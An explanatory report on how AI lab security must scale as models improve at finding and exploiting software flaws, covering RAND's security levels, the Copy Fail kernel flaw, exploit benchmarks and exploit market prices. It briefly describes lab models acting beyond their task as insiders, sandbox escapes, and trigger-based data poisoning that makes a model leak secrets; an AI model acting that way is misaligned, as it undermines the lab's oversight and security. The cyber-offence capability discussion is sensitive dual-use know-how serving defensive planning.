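# How AI lab security must grow as models get better at finding software vulnerabilities

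## What an AI lab must protect and how its security is graded

AI lab security protects the companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, against theft, sabotage and loss of control over their own systems. A lab here includes the company's offices, staff, research clusters and data centres. Labs run largely on the same software as other technology companies, and that software contains errors that let attackers in. AI models now find such errors quickly and cheaply, so each lab is improving a skill that others can use against it. Working out how much a lab's defensive effort must grow to keep up starts with what the lab could lose and who might take it.

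### What there is to steal or damage

Most work on the subject begins with model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model. The research organisation RAND (2024) explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* that they deserve attention first because they condense everything expensive about a model into one set of files. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million on training GPT-4, and Google nearly $200 million on Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs but still needs the model's architecture (the layout of the network, which the weights may partly reveal) and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent per 750 words or so. Whoever holds the weights can also strip out the lab's safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights. The defender's one natural advantage is the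 weights' size. Frontier weights fill terabytes, so copying them out takes time and should show up in network traffic, and a lab can confine them to a few closely watched servers.

Size does not help protect algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), illustrates their value with language models, where better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, close to a threefold gain each year. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a thief who steals a training method needs enough chips and engineers to use it but can then apply it to every later model. An insight may also be recorded in code and chat messages and known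 to a dozen people, or be short enough to leak through one overheard phone call.

The same paper lists 44 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at insights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. Of these, 38 come from the earlier RAND framework. The six new ones include coaxing information out of staff, learning it from former employees and reading it off a screen over someone's shoulder. The 20 security and AI experts consulted for the paper worried most about these human routes. Much theft of insights needs no software flaw.

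A lab also has to protect its research clusters, the machines on which it trains and tests models. An attacker who can run code there may be able to copy the weights or corrupt the training data or the model. Thiergart expects rival states to have a much stronger incentive for sabotage once labs use their models to do much of their own research, since losing a few months could then be decisive. Attackers mostly steal credentials (passwords, encryption keys, login cookies) to gain the access they need for such theft or sabotage, and they may get them indirectly. RAND describes a breach at LastPass, a company that stores other people's passwords, in which attackers used a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer to install software that recorded keystrokes. This gave them the password to sensitive company material. A fix for the media program had been available for more than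 two years.

### Outsiders, insiders and the lab's own models

The LastPass attackers were outsiders, who have to find a way in. Insiders already have access, but they usually have far less money and technical skill. Thiergart's example is an engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design from Google, a company with a reputation for strong security.

The lab's own models are a newer source of attack. A model that writes code or runs experiments for a lab holds credentials and can execute programs on internal machines, so if it acts beyond its task, it does so from the inside. Thiergart argues that labs should treat their models as a new kind of insider threat and build containment, even though she does not believe it would hold a vastly superhuman system indefinitely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe less dramatic cases, in which a coding assistant with access to the whole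 codebase may show restricted material to an employee without clearance, or an attacker may poison training data so that a model leaks insights when it meets a certain trigger. Progress in finding software flaws therefore strengthens both outsiders who rent or steal a model and the model already at work on the lab's network.

### The life of one vulnerability

A vulnerability, or flaw, is an error in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a change that removes the vulnerability. The three appear at different times, and most of the argument about lab security concerns the gaps between those times.

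Copy Fail is a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. It lets anyone with an ordinary account on a machine become "root", the administrator with complete control. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) traces the flaw to three changes. In 2011, developers added an encryption routine that used its caller's memory as scratch space. In 2015, they opened that part of the kernel to ordinary programs, and a rewrite the same year made the routine write slightly past the end of its assigned area. In 2017, a speed improvement put the kernel's cached copies of files where that stray write could reach them. Each change was reasonable by itself, but together they left a hole that stayed open for about nine years.

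Throughout that time, Copy Fail was a potential zero-day, a vulnerability that has no patch because those who could fix it don't know about it. Anyone might have found it and kept it secret. When two parties find the same flaw independently, the second discovery is called a rediscovery or collision. How long a secret flaw stays useful depends on how often this happens.

Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found and reported Copy Fail. He suspected that this part of the kernel handled cached files unsafely, and described this in a short prompt for Xint Code, the company's AI scanning tool. The scan took about an hour, which understates the total effort because Lee's earlier research had narrowed the search. Copy Fail was the most severe of several serious flaws it found, including a second way to gain root access. Results like these raise the discovery rate, the number of vulnerabilities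 found per unit of time in a given body of software.

Theori reported the flaw to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026, and the maintainers added a patch to the main kernel on 1 April. Public disclosure came on 29 April. The kernel's source code is public, so an attacker who read the patch carefully could have worked out the flaw during the four weeks before disclosure. In that period Copy Fail was no longer a zero-day, but it was not quite an N-day either, because an N-day is a publicly known vulnerability, usually with a patch that some users have not installed.

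UCLA's security office (2026) recorded that a reliable exploit for Copy Fail was on the code-sharing site GitHub within 24 hours of disclosure, and by 30 April the office was passing on reports of real attacks. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use (The Hacker News, 2026). The time to exploit is the time from a vulnerability's disclosure or patch to its first use in an attack, and it is negative if the attack comes first. For Copy Fail, it was about one day from disclosure or 29 days from the patch, if the first reported attacks were the first. An attacker must already have access to the machine to use Copy Fail, and *Vulnerability Affecting Linux* (2026), an alert from Canada's Cyber Centre, warned that the flaw is worse when combined with one that lets an attacker run code remotely. Such a combination is called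 an exploit chain.

A patch in the main kernel protects nobody until it reaches their machines. Most organisations get Linux through a distribution such as Ubuntu, which packages the kernel and issues its own updates. In the mailing-list thread *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, Greg KH (2026) gave the kernel maintainers' view of who passes the fix on: "Once it lands in Linus's tree, our role is over." Emily Shepherd disagreed on the same list. Meanwhile the exploit was public and, according to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, some major distributions had not yet shipped updates. By 30 April Ubuntu had offered a stopgap that switches off the affected part of the kernel (Stanescu, 2026, *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*). But Ubuntu's notice of kernel updates that fix the flaw, *USN-8277-1* (2026), is dated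 19 May, and the notice for kernels on Microsoft's Azure cloud, OSV's *USN-8310-1* (2026), followed a week later. After installing the update, owners still had to restart their machines, as Ubuntu's *USN-8279-1* instructs.

These dates give the two intervals that matter most to a defender. Patch latency is the time from a vulnerability's discovery to the fix running on the affected system. It was at least 57 days for a server that got its fixed kernel with the 19 May notice and was restarted the same day. The exposure window is the time during which a working exploit exists and the fix is not yet installed. For the same server, it lasted about 20 days, counting from the public exploit, or less if the owner used the stopgap. A lab has thousands of machines and many flaws to deal with at once, so its remediation capacity also matters. This is the number of vulnerabilities it can check and fix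 per unit of time, including testing and deploying the fixes.

### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

No lab will ever fix every flaw on every machine, so a lab can only be called secure relative to some attacker. RAND's 2024 framework defines security this way. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at frontier labs, and compiled 38 attack vectors for stealing model weights. They then sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a lab needs against the class with the same number.

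| Level | Attacks it should stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic efforts by professionals (OC2) | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
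| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions (OC4) | 100 people from varied professions, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The classes describe operations, so a capable state's low-effort attempt on a minor target belongs in a low class. Insiders do not fit the table's columns well, but RAND put them in OC3 because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a crime syndicate. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart all or most operations in its class, while for SL5 RAND requires only a plausible claim that the system can do so.

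SL1 means buying good commercial products and using their protections. SL2 means following industry best practice without gaps and keeping the weights on servers, never on laptops. At SL3 a lab must assume that the attacker is already inside or has a zero-day. It reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights and puts two independent layers of defence around them. To protect insights at this level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add segmentation, which means dividing a network so that breaking into one part does not give access to the rest. SL4 requires four independent layers, and at critical points RAND no longer trusts software, so hardware must limit how fast data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers and, except for models in production use, complete isolation from outside networks. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024, and a task force co-led by Thiergart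 has since been trying to make it an option for US labs.

Labs' own safety policies work similarly. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a lab must strengthen its safeguards before continuing.

### How an unchanged lab can lose a level

To decide which measures belong to which level, RAND had experts score each attack vector from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for each class of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic security. RAND then placed each protective measure in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector the measure blocks. Eight vectors were likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3, all but the two strongest classes, so a lab that aims for SL3 can leave them aside.

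The scores were estimates for 2024, and RAND warned that some might change substantially. If a cheap AI model made one of those eight vectors practical for a criminal group, the score for OC3 would rise above 1, and RAND's rule would then place the countermeasure in SL3. A lab without that countermeasure would drop from SL3 to SL2, even though its defenses had not changed.

This seems most likely to happen with zero-days. RAND distinguished sharply between an attacker with 2 zero-days and one with 50. Monitoring software and a few layers of defense can stop an attacker with 2, who runs out of flaws to exploit before getting through, but an attacker with 50 can break the monitoring as well. In 2024 RAND associated large stocks of zero-days with capable states, which can obtain them by law (China requires researchers to report flaws to the government first) or by spying on the people who find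 them. If a model can search a body of software in an hour, ten professionals with $1 million might build up such a stock themselves, and SL3's two layers were not designed to stop attackers who have one.

Whether the lab's security level has fallen depends on how OC3 is defined. RAND describes OC3 as operations comparable to those of ten experienced professionals. If that means ten professionals with the tools of 2024, the lab keeps its level and the criminals have moved up to OC4. Both readings are defensible, and the choice mainly affects the label, because in either case people whom the lab could once keep out can now get in. Because the table lists budgets, it is more natural to hold those fixed and let the lab's level fall.

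Cheaper attacks also lead to more attacks. RAND's scores concern a single operation, and it noted that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 64%. An attacker who can afford twenty attempts instead of one is therefore a much more serious threat, even without gaining any skill.

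If AI makes software attacks cheaper, that is enough to lower a lab's overall security grade, even if bribing an engineer costs as much as it always did. RAND treats its categories of attack as separate routes to the weights, and strength against one does not make up for weakness against another. For the same reason, a lab that fixed every flaw in its software would still have to protect its people and buildings.

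Where labs stand on this scale is not public. Thiergart informally estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4 and some well behind. That estimate is now dated, but if it was roughly right, the attackers to watch are those in OC3, because modest gains by criminal groups could make SL3 inadequate, and that is the level most labs were then working to reach.

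## How fast models are improving at finding and exploiting flaws

Whether ten professionals with $1 million could now build up a large stock of zero-days depends on how well AI models can do four tasks: find a flaw, prove that it is real, turn it into a working exploit, and carry the attack through a network that defenders may be monitoring. Models have improved at all four, but unevenly. A model that finds hundreds of errors in a program may give an attacker very little to use, because many errors only crash the program.

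### How researchers test each ability

Finding flaws is the hardest of the four to score, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in any large program. Evaluators can take old versions of software whose flaws have since come to light and count how many a model finds. SEC-bench Pro does this with 183 flaws in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the components that run JavaScript in Chrome and Firefox. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the benchmark's public grader could not accurately match what a model had triggered to the intended flaw, so OpenAI added a second AI agent to check. Evaluators can also point a model at current software and have experts confirm what it reports. That is closer to a real attack, but evaluators can't tell how many flaws the model missed.

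To prove that a flaw is real, a model must write an input that triggers it. CyberGym, a benchmark built from 1,507 real vulnerabilities, tests whether a model can do this from a short description of the flaw. ExploitGym provides the triggering input and tests whether the model can turn that input into an exploit. To test how well models break into networks, evaluators build cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, and measure how far into them a model can get.

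Earlier tests were hacking contests known as "capture the flag", in which a contestant breaks into a small purpose-built target to retrieve a secret string. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* cites OpenAI's own figures for one such exercise, on which GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. Fouad Matin of OpenAI attributed the danger to models working on their own for longer, and added that any defended environment would catch such attacks "pretty easily". Progress had been slower earlier. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute found that models went from completing just over 10% of apprentice-level security tasks in early 2024 to 50%, and that a model first completed an expert-level task in 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired its internal capture-the-flag test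 because its models could no longer improve their scores on it.

### Building exploits

Anthropic (2026) reported in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model solved 83% of CyberGym at the first attempt. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had solved 67%, and Opus 4.5, from the previous November, 51%. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 exploited 15 flaws and Mythos Preview exploited 157. In two months, scores rose by about a quarter on CyberGym and about tenfold on ExploitGym. The increases differ this much because CyberGym was running out of unsolved tasks, while Opus 4.6 had exploited so few flaws on ExploitGym that a real improvement produced a large multiple.

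*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of exploit building so far, with 898 tasks based on vulnerabilities in 161 ordinary open-source projects, in V8 and in the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It then has two hours and a single attempt to run code with privileges it should not have. To prove it succeeded, it must retrieve a secret string generated for that run. Other AI agents then read the record of each success to check that the exploit used the intended flaw.

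In the main experiment, the researchers switched off standard protections, such as the random placement of programs in memory. They then repeated every successful task with those protections on.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) | Total with protections on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
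| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |

Three other models managed 12 or fewer, and none of those exploits worked against the protections. The kernel results probably matter most to a lab, because Copy Fail is the same kind of exploit. Kernel exploits are also harder to build. Other programs running at the same time disturb the memory that the attacker is trying to arrange, and a failed attempt usually crashes the machine without showing why. Only the two strongest models produced more than one working kernel exploit.

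Protections stopped more than two thirds of Mythos Preview's exploits and more than four fifths of GPT-5.5's. A real attacker would face these protections, so the right-hand column is a better guide to the danger from a known flaw. But the test understates what models can do in other ways. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours per task, it kept finding new exploits well past the second hour, with no clear plateau, while Opus 4.6 had stopped improving after about 30 minutes. GPT-5.5 also took control of 90 more targets, and Mythos Preview 69 more, through a flaw other than the one supplied. The benchmark doesn't count these, although they would be just as useful to an attacker.

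Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Such estimates are imprecise, and the 90% interval for Mythos Preview runs from 3 to 13 months.

### The newest models against real software

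GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Mythos Preview's 157 successes amount to 17%. The two scores are not strictly comparable because OpenAI used a revised version with 869 tasks, capped how much text the model could produce, and set no time limit. However, the set-up alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

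Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known V8 flaws, but OpenAI warned that memorization may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead exploited a different published V8 flaw that it recalled from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark using only flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

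The most direct evidence about zero-days (previously unknown flaws) comes from two experiments in which OpenAI's security experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas or directions. Astra had the targets' source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. In the first experiment, it found several zero-days in a widely used browser and chained them into an exploit that escaped the sandbox, which is meant to confine malicious web pages. This took 29 hours on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. In the second, it attacked a hardened operating-system kernel and gained administrator access within 12 hours of starting. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to classify Astra as Critical for cybersecurity.

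Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it never broke a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. The two sets of findings can both be right, because "hardened" covers many configurations and OpenAI let Astra spend 41 hours on one browser. The evidence indicates that Astra can break some well-protected software given plenty of time, but not that it can do so reliably.

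Anthropic's closest counterpart, Claude Mythos 5.2, followed on 9 November. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that it was better at finding vulnerabilities than before. Its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, had already matched or beaten Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cyber tests. Labs are now also training models specifically for this work. In the same month, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws.

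### Getting through a whole network

A working exploit gets an attacker onto one machine. The AI Security Institute's first two cyber ranges tested what models could do after that, starting with access to a small company network. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, and a later version did so in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The later Mythos Preview version was also the first model to complete the other range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

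These networks were easy targets. The Decoder, citing the Institute's own caveats, noted that they had no active defenders or security tooling and that models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The Institute has since built harder ranges with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger controls. Its designers reviewed its security and did not plant a route in, so a model must find a path they did not know about.

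GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. A set-up error gave it a head start, and again nobody was defending the network.

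At $50 a run, twenty attempts would cost $1,000, the whole budget that RAND assigns to an amateur. But the jump from no successes to 12 out of 12 is weak evidence of how fast models are improving. If a single obstacle was stopping GPT-5.6 Sol, a modest gain in ability would have been enough to produce that jump.

Models seem to be worse at evading defenders than at the other skills. On a smaller set of exercises by Irregular, Astra averaged 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation and 100% on simulated network attacks, but only 52% on evasion. This result weakens but does not refute Matin's 2025 remark that a defended environment would catch these attacks. The Institute plans to add active defences to its ranges, which would test that claim directly.

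### How quickly manageable tasks get longer

To turn such results into a rate, evaluators need a scale that doesn't stop at 100%. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* rates tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them. The tasks cover skills such as reverse engineering and attacks on web applications. The Institute timed experts on more than a third of them and estimated the rest. It then used each model's successes and failures to calculate its time horizon, the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

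If the horizon grows exponentially, its length after *t* months is

L(t) = L₀ × 2^(t/d)

where L₀ is the starting length and *d* is the doubling time. In November 2025 the Institute estimated *d* at 8 months. In February 2026, fitting the models released since late 2024, it got 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model moved that figure only between 4.1 and 5.0. METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons on software engineering tasks, has data that imply 4.2 months over the same period, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. Two organisations with different tasks and somewhat different selections of models thus arrive at nearly the same rate. That is the best support the estimate has, though software engineering is only a neighbouring skill.

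Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend by so much that the suite could no longer measure them. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five. The AI Security Institute got these results while deliberately limiting the models to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task, compared with up to 100 million on its ranges. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated. The Institute could not tell whether April's jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Since then, Astra has improved on GPT-5.6 Sol by a wide margin, which makes a one-off less likely, but nobody has published a horizon for Astra.

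### What it costs to find and exploit a flaw

A fall in the price of finding flaws helps an attacker on a fixed budget as much as a rise in models' skill. For *The falling cost of a hack*, Xint, the business of the security company Theori whose scanner found Copy Fail, ran seven generally available models against one critical zero-day in V8 that was not in their training data. In an earlier test, the best model had run for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and by September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

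Xint sells AI vulnerability scanning and benefits from alarming numbers. The bigger problem is that the series follows a single flaw, which Xint already knew was there. If the cost of the search kept falling tenfold every two months, it would be a million times cheaper after a year, which is absurd as a forecast. The series probably captures the point at which ordinary models become able to find a particular flaw. The cost drops steeply at that point because a search that used to fail now succeeds quickly.

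An attacker searching unfamiliar code also pays for failed attempts, so the expected cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it works. ExploitGym reports both numbers and doesn't come from a scanner vendor, although several of its authors work at AI labs. GPT-5.5's successful runs cost an average of $23, but all its runs averaged about $35 and only 13% succeeded, so each working exploit cost about $260. The same calculation gives about $420 for GPT-5.4 and $1,300 for Claude Opus 4.6. Only 21 of GPT-5.5's exploits still worked against standard protections. Dividing the total cost of its original runs by 21 gives nearly $1,500 per exploit, not counting the cost of the repeat runs.

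The cost per exploit also fell fivefold from Opus 4.6 in February to GPT-5.5 in April, though part of that drop reflects a difference between two companies' models. Irregular estimated that Astra's cost per successful solution, across all its tests, was about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token. Judging by its number, Sol came out after GPT-5.5. If so, that threefold drop took at most about five months, which implies that costs halved roughly every three months. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also announced lower token prices along with the better models. These few data points come from different tests, and no independent group has yet tracked the cost of finding new flaws over time.

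A complete attack on hardened software takes far more work than Xint's 13-minute search, which only had to find a flaw. OpenAI's browser experiment ran for 41 hours with up to 64 helper agents and ended with a working exploit chain. If all 64 helpers had worked throughout, they would have used about 2,600 agent-hours. At the hourly rates for Xint's search (about $20) and GPT-5.5's ExploitGym runs (about $30), that would have cost roughly $50,000 to $80,000. This is only a rough estimate, because Astra may well cost more per hour than either. But even $80,000 is less than a tenth of the $1 million that RAND allows a crime syndicate for one operation.

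### Which growth rate applies to which attacker

These measurements disagree partly because they use different tests. Progress looks slow on a benchmark that models have nearly solved, such as CyberGym, and very fast on one that was nearly impossible a few months earlier. Tests with known targets and no defenders make models look more dangerous than they would be in a real attack, but they don't necessarily distort the rate of improvement. Suppose breaking into a defended network requires tasks four times as long as those in a cyber range. Models would then need two more doublings to do there what they now do in the range, which would take about nine months at a doubling time of 4.7 months. The measured doubling time would be wrong only if that factor of four were changing, for instance because models learn to exploit flaws faster than they learn to avoid detection.

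Safeguards affect only some attackers. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with the labs' filters against misuse switched off, and the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) did the same. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's default filters for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88% of attempts before the model took any action, and the other attempts made no progress towards an exploit. An outsider who rents a public model and can't get round its filters therefore gains much less than the benchmarks suggest.

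Filters don't stop someone who has stolen the weights, and a lab's own staff may run internal models without them, so the unfiltered results are the relevant ones in both cases. They also apply, after a delay, to anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights). The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it had tested by June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on short tasks and Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on its cyber ranges. That lag of 4 to 7 months is down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models, which means the models criminals can run on their own machines have been improving faster than frontier models. If the lag holds at 4 to 7 months, abilities like those Astra had in September 2026 will be freely available between January and April 2027.

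### A range of doubling times

For estimates of how much a lab's defences must grow, three doubling times cover most of the evidence.

| Case | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 8 months | 2.8 times | The AI Security Institute's estimate of November 2025 |
| Central | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | The Institute's estimate of February 2026, close to METR's |
| Fast | 3 months | 16 times | ExploitGym scores and costs per solution during 2026 |

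The fast case is the least certain. The share of ExploitGym tasks solved by OpenAI's models rose from 13% with GPT-5.5 in April to 42% with Astra in September, doubling every two and a half to three months. Starting from Mythos Preview's higher score gives a doubling time of a little under four months. Both estimates compare scores from two versions of the test, and the later version had no time limit, so some of the increase probably comes from changes in the test. The fall in Irregular's cost per solution suggests about the same rate of improvement, but it is based on only two models.

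The three cases also measure different things: the slow and central cases track the length of task a model can manage, while the fast case tracks how many known flaws it can exploit and at what price. None of them measures how fast models find flaws. A model that can handle tasks twice as long will not necessarily find twice as many flaws, since that also depends on how many are left and how well hidden they are. The central case more likely understates than overstates how fast attackers' ability is growing, because the Institute fitted it to models released before April 2026, and the leading models since then have done better than it predicted.

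## What exploit prices say about the cost of an attack

Instead of spending tens of thousands of dollars on computing, an attacker can buy an exploit that someone else has built. People have traded exploits for decades, and some security economists have suggested that the market price shows how hard a system is to break. If so, falling prices would show that AI is making attacks cheaper, without anyone running a benchmark. However, most of the well-known prices come from advertisements, which makes them less reliable as evidence.

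### Who buys and sells

Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay people who report flaws in their products. Google's programme paid out more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024 (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*). Its record payment for a single report was $605,000 in 2022, for a chain of five Android bugs (ForkLog, *The zero-day market*). The Zero Day Initiative, an intermediary that buys flaws and passes them to the vendor, usually pays between $500 and $150,000.

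A finder willing to leave the flaw unfixed can sell to a broker, a firm that buys exploits, turns them into finished tools and resells them. Brokers don't tell the vendor, because a patch would ruin the product. Their customers are mainly governments. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) describes many states turning to the open market for hacking tools. A leaked US budget for 2013 set aside $25.1 million for the National Security Agency to buy vulnerabilities covertly, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of about 150 prices. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, supplies the US and its allies. Operation Zero, in Russia, sold to buyers outside NATO, and the US imposed sanctions on it in February 2026. Spyware companies such as Italy's Hacking Team also buy exploits and build them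 into surveillance products for governments.

Criminals trade exploits on underground forums. In more than 20 listings covered by Kaspersky's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities*, the average asking price was about $100,000 for exploits that run code on a machine remotely and $60,000 for those that, like Copy Fail, give an ordinary user more control. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) found that prices on criminal markets were in line with or above those on legal ones. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) reports on a survey by the Russian security company BI.ZONE of listings from January to October 2026. Microsoft products made up 32% of the listings and Linux 7%, and some deals closed within six hours.

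These buyers pay for different things. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) separates the defect itself from an exploit primitive (a proven way to get something useful out of the defect), a complete exploit chain and access to the target, each with its own price. Bounty programmes mostly pay for defects, although Apple raised its top reward for a full chain to $2 million in 2025. Leaked documents from the Chinese contractor i-Soon put the price of access to one email inbox at $10,000 to $75,000.

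### What a buyer gets for the money

Hacking Team's emails leaked in 2015 and are still one of the best public records of real exploit deals. *Hacking Team* (Tsyrklevich, 2015) uses them to trace the company's purchases. A Russian freelancer, Vitaliy Toropov, sold it exploits for Flash, a browser plug-in, for $39,000 to $45,000 each. These sales were non-exclusive, so he could sell the same exploits to others. He charged about three times as much for exclusive rights, because each additional user makes it more likely that someone notices the attack and the vendor fixes the flaw. The premium for exclusivity varied a lot, since one broker took only 20% off a Firefox exploit for a buyer who didn't need it.

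Buyers also protect themselves against patches. Hacking Team paid Toropov about half the price up front and the rest over the next two months, provided the flaw was still unpatched. When Adobe fixed the flaw behind his third exploit within a month of the sale, Toropov supplied a replacement for free.

Sellers face the same risk before they complete a sale. In *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, Miller (2007) describes trying to help an acquaintance sell a PowerPoint exploit. The acquaintance found the flaw on 20 January 2007, and Miller agreed on a price of $12,000 with a security company. He then learned that Microsoft had patched the flaw on 13 February, and the sale collapsed. An exploit's price therefore depends on how long the buyer expects the flaw to stay secret, as well as on how hard the exploit was to build.

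### Price as a measure of security

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed using this kind of market to measure security. He defined a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. Cryptographers judge ciphers similarly, by how much an attacker would have to spend on the latest tools to crack them. Nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for a large program, so Schechter suggested finding it by offering rewards for vulnerabilities.

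If a researcher sells a working exploit for $50,000, the cost to break is at most $50,000, because a criminal could have bought it for the same sum. To get a lower limit, the developer offers $50,000 for every new vulnerability and fixes each one that people report. Anyone who could still find another for less would profit by reporting it, so once the reports stop, the cost to break is probably at least $50,000. The developer can avoid overpaying by starting with a small reward and raising it. Ozment (2004) later reworked the scheme as an auction.

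The lower limit on the cost of an attack holds only while the offer to buy the exploit is open. If the cost of finding and exploiting flaws halves every three months, as the few figures from 2026 suggest, a system that cost $1 million to break a year ago would cost $62,500 today.

Schechter also pointed out that a thief who can reuse an exploit spreads its cost over several thefts. AI labs run much of the same software, so one exploit chain might work against several of them. Even if a thief used it only once, a chain bought at Crowdfense's highest advertised price of $9 million would cost less than an eighth of the $78 million OpenAI reportedly spent training GPT-4. Software that costs about that much to break can't by itself deter a state that wants the weights.

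### Confirmed sales

Every confirmed sale gives an upper limit in Schechter's sense, for one product at one time. Few such sales are public.

| Year | What was sold | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Remote exploit for a common Linux program | US government agency | $50,000 |
| 2012 | iPhone exploit | US government contractor | $250,000 |
| 2013–15 | Three Flash exploits, non-exclusive | Hacking Team | $39,000 to $45,000 each |
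| 2014–15 | Adobe Reader exploit | Hacking Team | $80,500 |
| 2016 | A way past the passcode of an iPhone 5C | FBI | $900,000 |
| 2022–25 | Eight stolen exploits | Operation Zero | $1.3 million in total |

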